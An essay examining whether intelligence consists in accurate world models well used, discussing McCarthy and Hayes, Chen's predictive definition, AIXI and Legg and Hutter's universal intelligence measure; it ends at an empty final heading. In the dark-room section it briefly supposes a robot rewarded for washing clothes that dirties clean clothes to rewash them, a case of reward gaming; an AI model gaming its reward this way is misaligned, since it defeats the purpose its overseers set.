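# Is greater intelligence the better use of better world models?

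## What the claim says

The claim is that one agent is more intelligent than another because it has more accurate internal models of itself, its surroundings and what it is trying to affect, and uses them better. An internal model is anything in the agent that lets it predict what would happen if it acted in different ways. A chess player who foresees the reply to a move has one, and so does a driver who knows that the bridge jams at five o'clock.

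The idea is nearly as old as research on artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) required an intelligent entity to have an adequate model of the world, including its own goals and mental processes, and to be clever enough to answer questions and act on the basis of that model. Researchers still disagree about what intelligence is, and several rival accounts don't include models. Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the claim, which can mean at least three different things.

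### The terms

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and whose behaviour an observer can score against a goal. Dogs and chess programs are both agents. An agent's environment is everything that its actions affect and its observations come from, including other agents. Its policy is the rule that maps its goal and what it has observed to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a after a history h of observations and actions, when the task is g. An agent can have a policy without thinking ahead. A printed list of situations with an action beside each would count as one.

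A world model is information in the agent that predicts what will follow from its possible actions. If the environment moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) when the agent takes action a, then a world model is an estimate of those probabilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) accepts any estimate whose error stays within some bound ε. Some such allowance seems unavoidable. *World model*, an entry in a wiki on the theory of agents, points out that an agent could not typically represent the world perfectly, so a useful definition has to include a measure of how wrong the model may be. When part of the environment is hidden, the agent needs a fuller model, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes the hidden state and how observations arise from it. For example, a driver in fog has to guess where the other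 cars are before she can predict what braking will do.

Not everyone uses "world model" this way. Zhu calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to predictors of what an action will do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria only for whether a network represents the state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to later work. A network that tracks the positions of pieces on a board might meet those criteria without predicting what any move would do. Evidence that a network has a world model in this narrower sense is therefore not enough to show that an agent could plan with it.

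World models can be explicit or implicit. Designers build an explicit world model as a separate part of the agent, typically a simulator that the agent runs to predict where an action leads. An implicit one has no separate part built for it, but an investigator can recover it from the agent's behaviour or internal states. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes the two by mechanism, in that explicit models simulate, while implicit ones store knowledge of the world in learned representations and reason over those. Agents built on language models don't fit this division neatly. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), their world models are usually scattered across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and the code that runs the agent, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

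Using a model means turning its predictions into actions through search, planning, and choosing what to compute. Choosing what to compute matters because no real agent can work out every consequence of what it knows. The AI pioneers Newell and Simon (1976) described intelligence under limited processing resources as "making wise choices of what to do next". Two chess programs can know the rules equally well, and so predict equally well which position follows each move, but one may waste its time on hopeless lines.

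Regret is how far an agent's result falls short of the best possible result in the same task. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed reference machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of tosses. Some definitions of intelligence use Kolmogorov complexity to give simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

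### What the agent models, and two ways to improve

The claim covers three things for an agent to model. The first is the target, which is the part of the environment the agent is trying to affect. A doctor's target, for example, is the patient's illness. In a contest, the target is the opponent, and the information used to predict what the opponent will do is called an opponent model.

The agent also has to model itself. A self-model is information that predicts the agent's own behaviour, abilities or internal states. A climber who overestimates her reach can fall even if she knows the rock well. For an AI system, the relevant facts can be basic. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two examples, "I run on computing hardware" and the fact that the system stops if someone switches that hardware off.

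A world model also covers the rest of the environment, such as the weather on the climber's mountain. These divisions are convenient, but the parts overlap. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* lists seven components of a world model and says that they overlap too, since a model of what a tool does is a special case of a model of cause and effect, and a model of the task depends on a model of the other agents involved. Similarly, when a negotiator's target tries to anticipate her offers, she cannot model the target without some model of herself.

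As for being better, an agent can have a more accurate model or make better use of the model it has. McCarthy and Hayes called these the epistemological and the heuristic parts of intelligence. One might doubt that the two come apart so neatly, and in general they don't, but control theory has a case in which something very close to this division is exact. Zhu sets it out. Take a system whose state changes linearly, with costs that are quadratic and noise that is Gaussian, and let the controller see only noisy readings of the state. The best controller first estimates the state with a Kalman filter, a procedure that predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. It then applies the very rule that it would apply if it could see the state directly:

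a = −K ŝ

Here ŝ is the estimate and K is a table of gains that depends on the dynamics and the cost function, not on how good the estimate is, so an engineer can improve the estimator without changing the rule. Outside this special setting, the agent's uncertainty often changes what it should do. For example, a driver unsure whether a bridge is open may do best to stop and ask, which would be pointless if she knew.

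### Four agents and two routes

A small example shows the difference between having an accurate world model and using it well. Four agents each have to deliver a parcel before a shop closes. Route 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and route 2 with probability 0.5. All four agents have the correct probability for route 2, but they differ in what they believe about route 1 or in how they act on that belief.

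| Agent | Believed chance on route 1 | Route taken | True chance of success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

B correctly picks the route that looks better on its figures, but one of those figures is false. C has the true figures, but its planner never compares the routes, and it takes route 2. Over a thousand attempts, B and C would each deliver about 200 fewer parcels than A on average. Richens and colleagues measure this shortfall as a share of the best achievable chance of delivery, which for B and C is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

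B and C have equal losses but different faults. B will switch if it is told the true figure for route 1, but telling C changes nothing because C already has the figure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) distinguishes failures of state estimation, like B's, from failures of control, like C's, in language-model agents doing long tasks such as running a shop, and argues that the two need different fixes. An investigator can't tell which kind of failure occurred from a record of deliveries, and has to find out what the agent believes or change the task and watch what happens.

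*STOCKTAKE* adds that an agent should be compared with a policy that sees only what the agent sees, which affects how harshly to judge B. Suppose B had watched five trips along route 1, of which two succeeded. Its figure of 0.4 would then be a fair reading of the evidence. A route with a true success rate of 0.7 gives exactly two successes in five trips about 13% of the time. So although B looks like a poor modeller next to an all-knowing dispatcher, it made no mistake by the standard of an agent that had only those five trips to go on.

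C is less contrived than it may look. Researchers have found that language models can also know which option is better and take another, and they call this the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a test on a bandit task, where a player chooses repeatedly among several slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The model had to score each arm by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus for arms it had seldom tried, and then act on the scores. It gave the correct arm the highest score in 89% of its written rationales, but often chose a different one.

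*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired each decision with separate factual questions about the same situation. It found that the gap between reading the situation correctly and acting well was the main source of error in every strong system tested. The causes included failing to combine facts, being distracted by irrelevant cues and choosing the wrong next sub-goal. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, one model read the situation almost perfectly, yet telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points. No amount of extra facts could produce that gain. These results fit C's diagnosis rather well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated agents' beliefs in simple grid worlds from both their reports and their internal representations. It concludes that some failures arise between information and action, but that such measurements alone cannot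 identify the cause of each one.

D's estimate for route 1 is wrong, but D has no regret because it still ranks route 1 first, as it would with any estimate above 0.5. This is true only while these are the only two routes. Suppose a third route opens that succeeds with probability 0.8, and every agent knows this. D still chooses route 1, because it estimates that route's probability of success at 0.9, and now has a regret of 0.1. B, whose error was larger than D's, takes the new route and has no regret.

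### Three readings of the claim

Taken as a definition, the claim is that being intelligent just means modelling things well and using the models well. No observation could confirm or refute this. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a test for such definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact concept replacing a loose everyday one is satisfactory or unsatisfactory, not right or wrong. Carnap asked that the new concept stay close to the old use of the word, be exact and simple, and help science state general laws. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact enough but has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.

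The evidence for or against a definition is therefore largely what people would say about particular cases. In a comment on *disentangling competence and intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagines a system that forms highly accurate beliefs about the world but has neither the ability nor the desire to change it. The reader would call it very intelligent. Anyone who agrees will want to drop "uses them better" from the definition. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, instead treat intelligence as how well a system applies the knowledge it has. By that standard, B did nothing unintelligent and only C falls short.

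On the second reading, the claim is that good models are necessary for an agent to be highly capable. One solid counterexample would refute this, and a proof could establish it for the agents and environments the proof covers. Richens and colleagues have published such a proof for agents that achieve many multi-step goals. "Highly capable" has to mean capable across a range of tasks. Otherwise the claim is false, because an agent that always takes the route numbered 1 does as well as A without having any figures. If implicit models count, a critic can't refute the claim by showing that the designers of a successful agent never gave it a model. The critic would have to show that no model can be recovered from the agent.

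Someone can accept the definition without accepting the necessity claim. McCarthy and Hayes defined intelligence in terms of models, but granted that some entities might behave intelligently without being organised that way. The necessity claim also doesn't imply sufficiency, as C shows.

The third reading is a claim of degree: of two agents, the one with the better models does better. Without qualification, this is false even in the parcel example, where C has a more accurate model than D but delivers fewer parcels. The obvious repair is to compare only agents that use their models equally well. In this example, among agents that always take the route with the highest figure, none can do better than one whose figures are all true. But most comparisons are between two imperfect models, and the more accurate one can still lead to a worse choice. An agent that put route 1 at 0.45 would be nearer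 the true 0.7 than an agent that put it at 1.0, but it would choose the worse route. So the claim of degree is best read as a tendency over many tasks, or as a claim about the errors that change decisions.

To test whether agents with more accurate world models tend to perform better, researchers can measure model accuracy and performance across many agents and see whether the two rise together. A correlation would be suggestive at best, because a larger network or more training might improve both the model and the planner. A better experiment is to change an agent's model, keep its planner the same, and check whether performance rises or falls with the model's accuracy.

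## The view that intelligence is good models, well used

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people and animals carry in their heads a "small-scale model" of the world and of their own possible actions, which they use to try out alternatives, pick the best one and prepare for events. He described thinking in three steps. The thinker turns an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and turns the result back into something in the world, as an engineer does when building a bridge from a design.

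A model in Craik's sense has to work like the thing it models in the ways that matter, but it doesn't have to look like it. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. Its parts add several regular motions together, much as the pulls of the sun and moon combine to raise the tides, so it can predict the height of the water in a harbour on a date months ahead. A captain can use it to find out in advance on which day his ship would run aground.

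Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, made a related claim about the brain in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. In his memory-prediction account, the neocortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain) stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what the senses will pick up next. Hawkins gives the example of a person whose front door is altered while they are out, perhaps by moving the knob an inch or making the door heavier. They would notice as soon as they tried to open it. The brain can't check a list of every possible change to the door, he argues, so it must already have predicted how the door would feel. Hawkins holds that intelligence consists in prediction, and that someone lying still in the dark can be intelligent. Craik's model, by contrast, is for choosing between actions, so the two accounts differ over whether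 using a model well is part of intelligence or only a result of it.

O'Reilly's essay *In search of a model for modeling intelligence*, which credits its main idea to the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, claims that greater intelligence comes from richer models, and above all from "runnable" ones, which let the agent see what an action would lead to without taking it. Its examples run from bacteria, which swim towards food using a very simple model, to people, who can predict how others will react. If a bacterium has a model, though, one might worry that everything does. The essay argues for looking inside the agent because a definition by behaviour describes the end point but not how a builder could reach it. That is a good reason for builders to study models, but it doesn't make the behavioural definition wrong, just as a doctor can define fever by a thermometer reading without knowing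 what causes it.

### Prediction, and the ability to benefit from it

Chen defends the view by elimination, judging six definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four criteria. A definition should not do badly on any of them, though simplicity counts least. To judge whether a definition would help science, he asks whether researchers can test for intelligence as it defines it, and whether an agent that does well in the test will also do well outside it. He thinks the definition based on prediction does better than the other five.

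| Intelligence as | Chen's main complaint |
|---|---|
| IQ score | It leaves out animals, infants and anyone else who can't take the test |
| Solving complex problems | "Complex" has no fixed meaning, least of all across people and machines |
| Maximising reward | A good result doesn't show that the agent foresaw it |
| Adapting to environments | Viruses and tardigrades would count as intelligent |
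| Learning efficiently | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |

The complaint about reward starts from the marshmallow experiment, in which a child who puts off eating a sweet gets more sweets later. A child who waits gets the same number of marshmallows whether she foresaw the larger reward or waited for some other reason. This is a problem for a single test, but over a hundred varied choices luck would mostly even out, and a child who kept doing well would probably be foreseeing something. The tardigrade, a tiny animal that survives freezing, is also a weak counterexample to any definition that requires success at many different goals. Chen anticipates this objection and points to jumping spiders, which vary their hunting movements with the type of prey. But one could just as well conclude that jumping spiders have some intelligence.

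Chen argues for prediction on the grounds that it explains how an agent reaches its goals, which rival views mostly leave out. The agent takes in information, predicts what each action would lead to, and picks one. Predictions are also easy to check, and some intelligence tests already measure them. In Raven's matrices, for example, the examinee completes a sequence of shapes. Chen goes too far when he adds that an agent without prediction would in effect act at random, because an agent that only follows a printed list may do very well if the list is good.

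Still, Chen doesn't think prediction is enough for intelligence. Suppose two people foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence were prediction alone, they would be equally intelligent. He therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. The benefit has to come from the prediction, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The benefit can go to someone else, such as the agent's family, if that is what the agent values.

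Chen calls the second ability gainability, which consists of thinking of actions open to the agent and judging how good the resulting states would be. In one of his examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil for now, expecting it to get cheaper. The other reserves the olive presses while they are cheap and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their forecasts are equally good, but the second person thought of a better action. Some researchers who define intelligence by prediction leave benefit out because observers can disagree about what is beneficial. For instance, an animal that licks its wound looks clever to someone who thinks licking helps it heal and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection. Chen replies that the everyday concept of intelligence has the same subjective element, so a definition may include it.

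Chen suggests testing the two abilities separately in a simulated world. To assess a laundry robot, the tester would ask it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and later measure how wet the clothes are. This would catch a robot that forecasts rain correctly but leaves the washing outside. Chen also concludes that the AI agents now in commercial use aren't intelligent, partly because they only react to input and cannot predict unprompted. That conclusion looks doubtful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI runs that moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which seems hard to do without planning ahead.

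Chen also gives no rule for combining the two abilities, which is a larger gap. If one agent predicts better and another benefits more, his definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

### AIXI

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines good models with good use of them and has an exact formula for each. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) reasons that intelligent action needs good decisions, good decisions need predictions, and predictions typically come from models that the agent learns from what it has observed. He names universal learning and planning as AIXI's two key elements.

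At each step k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. It continues until some final step m. The formula for the model is:

Model: ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

Here ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Each program takes in actions and outputs what the agent would observe, so it is a hypothesis about the environment. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. A program that gets any past observation wrong drops out of the sum. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, gives a version that weights each computable environment directly, with a weight that falls as its Kolmogorov complexity rises. In both versions, ξ is a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.

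The second formula turns these predictions into an action:

Use: aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The symbol in round brackets after each max or Σ is the variable it ranges over. The rule is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, the agent adds up the rewards and weights the total by that future's probability under the model. It then works back to the present, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at every step. The argmax returns the first action of the best plan.

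For example, suppose that only two programs still fit everything the agent has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and that one step remains. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise. Action B gives 0.5 if the shorter program is right and 5 if the longer one is. The expected rewards are about 0.89 for A and exactly 1 for B, so AIXI takes B, even though A is better if the more probable program is right.

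AIXI's planning is perfect by definition, so any shortfall in its results comes from its model. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains that if the designer knew the true environment, she could use its probabilities in place of AIXI's model, ξ, and the agent would then be the best possible one for that environment. AIXI is therefore an extreme case of agent B from the parcel example, because only its figures can be wrong.

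No computer can run AIXI, because its model formula needs the output of every program and some programs never finish. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces the problem to the lack of any general method for determining whether a given program will halt. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps might print the right observation on the next one. Simplified versions of AIXI can be run. One limits the programs' length and running time. Another, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture of all environments with a mixture of simple statistical models that use only a limited stretch of recent history, and replaces exhaustive planning with random sampling of possible futures. Hutter reports that this agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a small form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

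AIXI gives the view some support. Hutter and Shane Legg measure intelligence by success across many environments, with no mention of models, yet AIXI, the agent that scores highest on their measure, consists of a model and a planner. Genewein and colleagues treat the theory behind AIXI as describing the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. But Hutter and Legg's result is partly built into their measure, which weights environments by simplicity, as AIXI's model does. The result also doesn't show that an agent with limited computing power should have the same two parts.

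AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on the starting weights, which vary with the choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", due to Jan Leike and Hutter, that gives high probability to an environment which pays nothing ever again if the agent once departs from some fixed policy. Suppose the policy is to sit still. As long as sitting still promises more than some small amount of reward, the agent keeps sitting. It may predict everything that it goes on to see, and it plans perfectly, but it never finds out that getting up was safe. So a model can be accurate about everything that happens and still be a bad guide to action, if it is wrong about what the agent doesn't try. (AIXI also has no model of itself, which an agent outside its environment, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, does not need.)

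### A predictor that never acts

The first section mentioned a system that forms very accurate beliefs about the world but has no wish or ability to change it. Hawkins can call it intelligent. Chen would refuse, on the grounds that weather-forecasting systems predict the future and most people don't consider them intelligent. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) also argues that having a model is not enough for intelligence. Gases and liquids follow physical laws, which he calls models of a sort, but they have no goals and can't choose between alternatives.

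Neither example settles the question. One might call a weather system unintelligent because it predicts only the weather. A system that could also forecast elections, chess games and what a given person would say next would be much harder to call unintelligent, though it would act no more than the weather system does.

A better reply is that a passive predictor may have a poorer model of the world than its accuracy suggests. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. A system trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict that patients on the drug die more often than others. But if the doctors stopped prescribing the drug because of this prediction, more patients might die. The system accurately predicts what will happen while the doctors prescribe as before, but that doesn't mean it can predict what would happen if they changed.

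In a comment on *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026), a post about the goals of intelligent agents, one reader describes decision transformers, which are close to being passive predictors used to choose actions. The designer trains a network to predict recorded play, for example of Atari games, then chooses a move by having it predict what a player would do next in a game the player eventually wins. According to the reader, this works fairly well and takes little computing. However, the network doesn't model cause and effect, so accidental patterns in the records easily distort its choices, and it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to win.

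AIXI's model is a more favourable case for Hawkins. Without the planning formula, it would be a passive predictor, but it would still assign a probability to what would follow from each possible action. It would lack only a goal and a search procedure. Whether it would count as intelligent without them seems to depend on what "intelligent" means, and people's intuitions differ.

### The dark room

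Some versions of the view make accurate prediction the purpose of action as well as the means. The best known is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep surprise low. The surprise of a sensation is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave it. One objection is that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected happens in it. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

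The usual reply is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's sensations are, which a dark room does reduce, from how surprising they are given what the agent expects. If an animal's model gives a 1% chance to an hour of total darkness during its waking time, each such hour brings −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, of surprise. A bat whose model gives the same hour a 99% chance gets about 0.01 bits and can stay where it is. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that minimising free energy only fits the model to the world unless the agent has built-in preferences, in which case it also seeks out the sensations it prefers.

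This gets the animal out of the dark room, but by storing its needs in its model as expectations. A starving animal would have to keep expecting food even when its recent experience gave it no reason to. Such a model mixes what the animal predicts with what it needs, so making its predictions more accurate could make the animal worse at staying alive. It seems simpler to keep the goal separate from the model, as Chen and Hutter do. AIXI would leave the dark room as soon as it expected more reward outside. But a separate goal can also trap an agent. Chen imagines a robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes, so it dirties clean clothes to wash them again.

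### How a model reaches its predictions

Ngo objects to defining a world model as something that generates predictions. He writes that this is like defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which may be correct but leaves out the interesting part, the arguing and bargaining. He suggests that a world model may consist of many smaller, partial models that sometimes disagree, and that the main question is how they agree enough to produce a single prediction. He says he doesn't know the answer. He considers a network of beliefs that can contradict one another, with a procedure that extracts the overall set of probabilities that contradicts them least. But he is suspicious of any such global measure of inconsistency, and is more interested in approaches that settle most disagreements locally.

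How a model works may not matter for ranking two agents if one predicts better than the other on every question, since that agent has the more accurate model however it arrived at its predictions. But nobody can test an agent on every question, and how its model works is evidence about how it will do on the rest. A printed tide table and Kelvin's tide-predicting machine might agree on every date in the table. After the last date the table is useless, but the machine can keep making predictions, and an operator can reset it for a different harbour. Craik's account can explain this difference because it requires a model to work like the thing it models, while Chen's definition mentions only the accuracy of the predictions and the benefit from them.

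AIXI answers Ngo's question exactly. When programs make different predictions about what comes next, it counts each prediction in proportion to its program's weight. But this requires considering every possible program, and an animal deciding whether to run from a noise has less than a second to reconcile its conflicting predictions.

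## The view that intelligence is success across many environments

Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, devised the measure of intelligence on which AIXI scores highest. An agent's score depends only on how well it does, not on what goes on inside it.

Legg and Hutter started from other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists some seventy, about half from psychologists and the rest from AI researchers, reference works and professional bodies. The psychologist Edwin Boring defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. The AI researcher Roger Schank defines it as "getting better over time". The *American Heritage Dictionary* defines it as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", which is close to the claim that intelligence is using good models well.

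Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They used these features to define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because, they argue, an agent would need both to succeed so widely.

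The survey shows that this definition is fairly mainstream, though Legg and Hutter grant that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct. Some of the seventy definitions surveyed fit it badly. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon, for example, defined intelligence in 1921 as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge one has. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and reply that knowledge is not enough unless the agent can use it for something.

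### The measure

*Universal Intelligence* turns the informal definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's score. The agent, π, enters the formula only as a policy.

An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Its rewards also define the goal, so the formula has no separate term for it. Legg and Hutter (2006) explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, while explaining the goal in words would rule out animals that don't understand language, such as cats and dogs. A reward works on any agent that seeks it, as a treat works on a dog. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. Always guessing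 one head is best if the coins are fair, but a better agent keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many steps are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 on every step. After 100 steps the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose how patient an agent should be, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How much early success counts then depends on how each environment spreads out its rewards.

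E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It includes games of chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the toss.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in AIXI's model. The reason for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. By giving simple environments more weight, the measure gives higher scores to agents that expect simple patterns. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, though, because it might give the full reward whatever the agent does.

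The weights also help with Chen's complaint that a good result may be luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note a sensible player will say yes, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and live. That player does better in this game. But the same game without the shooting has a shorter description, so it gets more weight, and the sensible player should therefore score higher over the two games together.

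### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. Agent P does very well in the simplest and badly in the other two. Agent Q is mediocre in the simplest and excellent in the other two.

| Complexity | Weight | P's expected reward | Q's expected reward | Added to P's score | Added to Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2250 | 0.1500 |
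| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.0563 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Total | | | | 0.238 | 0.210 |

P ranks higher, even though Q does better in two of the three environments and has twice P's average reward (0.8 against 0.4). The 8-bit environment hardly matters, since going from total failure to perfect success there would add less than 0.004 to an agent's score.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to this bias towards simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. He proposes treating environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more in it, so Q would beat P by two votes to one. With infinitely many voters, a simple majority may not exist, so his method needs a rule (an ultrafilter) for which sets of environments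 count as winning. Some of these rules don't leave the decision to a single environment, but logicians have proved that nobody can give a concrete example of one.

Some such bias seems unavoidable in any weighted sum. If infinitely many environments have weights that add up to a finite total, a finite number of them must carry almost all the weight. Legg and Hutter chose to give most of the weight to simple environments.

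Legg and Hutter apply the measure to some simple agents to check that it ranks them sensibly. The lowest-ranked agent acts at random. The next keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the action with the best record. A third bases its table on the last two steps, so it can learn to alternate between two actions when only a change is rewarded. The fourth has the same table as the third but looks two rewards ahead. This helps it on a playground slide, where climbing gives no reward but sliding down on the next step gives sixteen times the reward for resting. The third agent considers only the next reward, so it mostly stays at the bottom.

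The third agent has a better model than the second, and the fourth uses its model better than the third. Although the formula doesn't mention models, in these examples an agent's score rises with both the quality of its model and how well it uses that model, the two things that matter on the model view. Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking informally. A longer table takes longer to fill, so the third agent could do worse than the second in an environment where only the last step matters.

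IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the second agent because it can only play chess. It would still beat that agent at chess every time, so even if the higher scorer usually wins a conflict, as some people claim, it doesn't win every contest.

No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness. The best definition of a random sequence is that it has no pattern, which no one can fully check, but statisticians can still test for many particular patterns. Similarly, a tester could try an agent on a large sample of environments, using a computable measure of complexity that accounts for running time.

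### Why judge by behaviour

The formula uses only observations, actions and rewards, so in principle it applies to a person, a fly or a chatbot. Anyone who defines intelligence by listing abilities, such as reasoning and planning, has to guess which ones matter and may leave out some that people lack. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they are. This also avoids some disputes, since two biologists who disagree about whether a bacterium has a model of its surroundings can still agree on how much food it finds.

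With a behavioural definition, researchers can also use proofs and experiments to find out whether intelligent agents need good models. The model view, taken as a definition, assumes that they do.

A drawback of this view is that some agents score lower than many people would expect. The accurate forecaster that never acts would score about the same as a stone. If its forecasts count as actions, it would do well in environments that reward correct forecasts and poorly in most others. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract way, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This seems hasty, because people could read such an agent's forecasts and act on them.

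### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the reference machine. Any such machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to a description. But even a small change in complexity can reverse a ranking. If a different machine gave the first two environments in the example a complexity of 3 bits each, instead of 2 and 4, Q would overtake P, with a score of about 0.191 against 0.138.

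Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, but expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that without some restriction on the machine, the choice can determine almost all of an agent's score. Their argument can be illustrated with an AIXI built on one machine and an environment that gives no further reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, but maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. On some other reference machine, this environment has such a short description that it carries 99% of the weight. Scored on that machine, AIXI gets at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with any other action gets at least 0.99. They also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to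 the maximum.

Leike and Hutter prove that when the set includes all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever two policies differ in a way that matters, there is an environment that gives reward forever if the agent makes the first policy's choice and never if it makes the second's. Any ranking by success across all these environments therefore depends on how much weight each one gets, and so on the choice of machine.

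Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are contrived, so it is hard to give the natural reply and rule them out. One attempt was to find a preferred set of weights over the machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, but Leike and Hutter report that no such set exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. They note that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. It also may not exclude all the bad machines, such as the one behind the dogmatic prior, which keeps AIXI sitting still as long as AIXI expects more than some small reward. If that threshold is 1% of the maximum, this machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

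The problem is probably less serious in practice than the proofs suggest. A tester who used an ordinary programming language would be unlikely to give most of the weight to an environment designed to punish one agent's first move. Large differences between agents might well show up on any machine that people would choose, but the ranking of close agents, such as P and Q, could depend on which machine is used.

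### Block's lookup table

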